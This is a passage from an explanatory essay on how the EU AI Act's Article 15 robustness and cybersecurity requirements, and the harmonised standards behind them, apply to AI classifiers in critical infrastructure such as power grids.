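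The standards matter because the Act gives no numbers. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* identifies this presumption as a distinctive feature of the European approach. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

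Existing AI standards may not suit a power or water plant. In 2025 CISA and its partners observed that international AI standards mainly addressed ordinary information technology. They pointed operators to documents from ETSI, the European standards body, including baseline security requirements for AI models, but told them to check whether the documents applied to their sector.

### Resilient, or appropriately protected?

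Bastounis and colleagues doubt that developers can achieve the resilience the Act demands. They quote the requirement as worded in Parliament's 2023 amendments and contrast it with the many defences that have been broken and the theorems on inevitable vulnerability. They conclude that regulators who write general, unquantified rules about reliability must acknowledge those theorems.

The adopted text gives developers more latitude than that objection suggests. After requiring resilience, it requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in this, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page says solutions should be tailored to a system's risks and context. The measures may detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them. On this reading, a developer could comply by combining a moderately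 robust classifier with independent sensors, authenticated signals and a tested fallback, without proving that no adversarial example exists.

This interpretation is more convincing because a duty to eliminate every adversarial example would make the words "appropriate to the relevant circumstances" pointless. The theorems also give limited support to the stricter reading, since they assume that data are spread out in many dimensions, while a plant's normal readings follow a few closely related patterns.

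The objection that the rules lack numbers is harder to answer. Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the provisions. They try to connect the provisions' legal terms with machine learning research, partly to help writers of standards and benchmarks. A standard for a grid classifier would need to specify how many meters an attacker may control, how much the attacker knows, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Without such limits, a developer who uses adversarial training to raise a detector's catch rate for evasive attacks from 26% to 53% can't tell from Article 15 whether that is enough.
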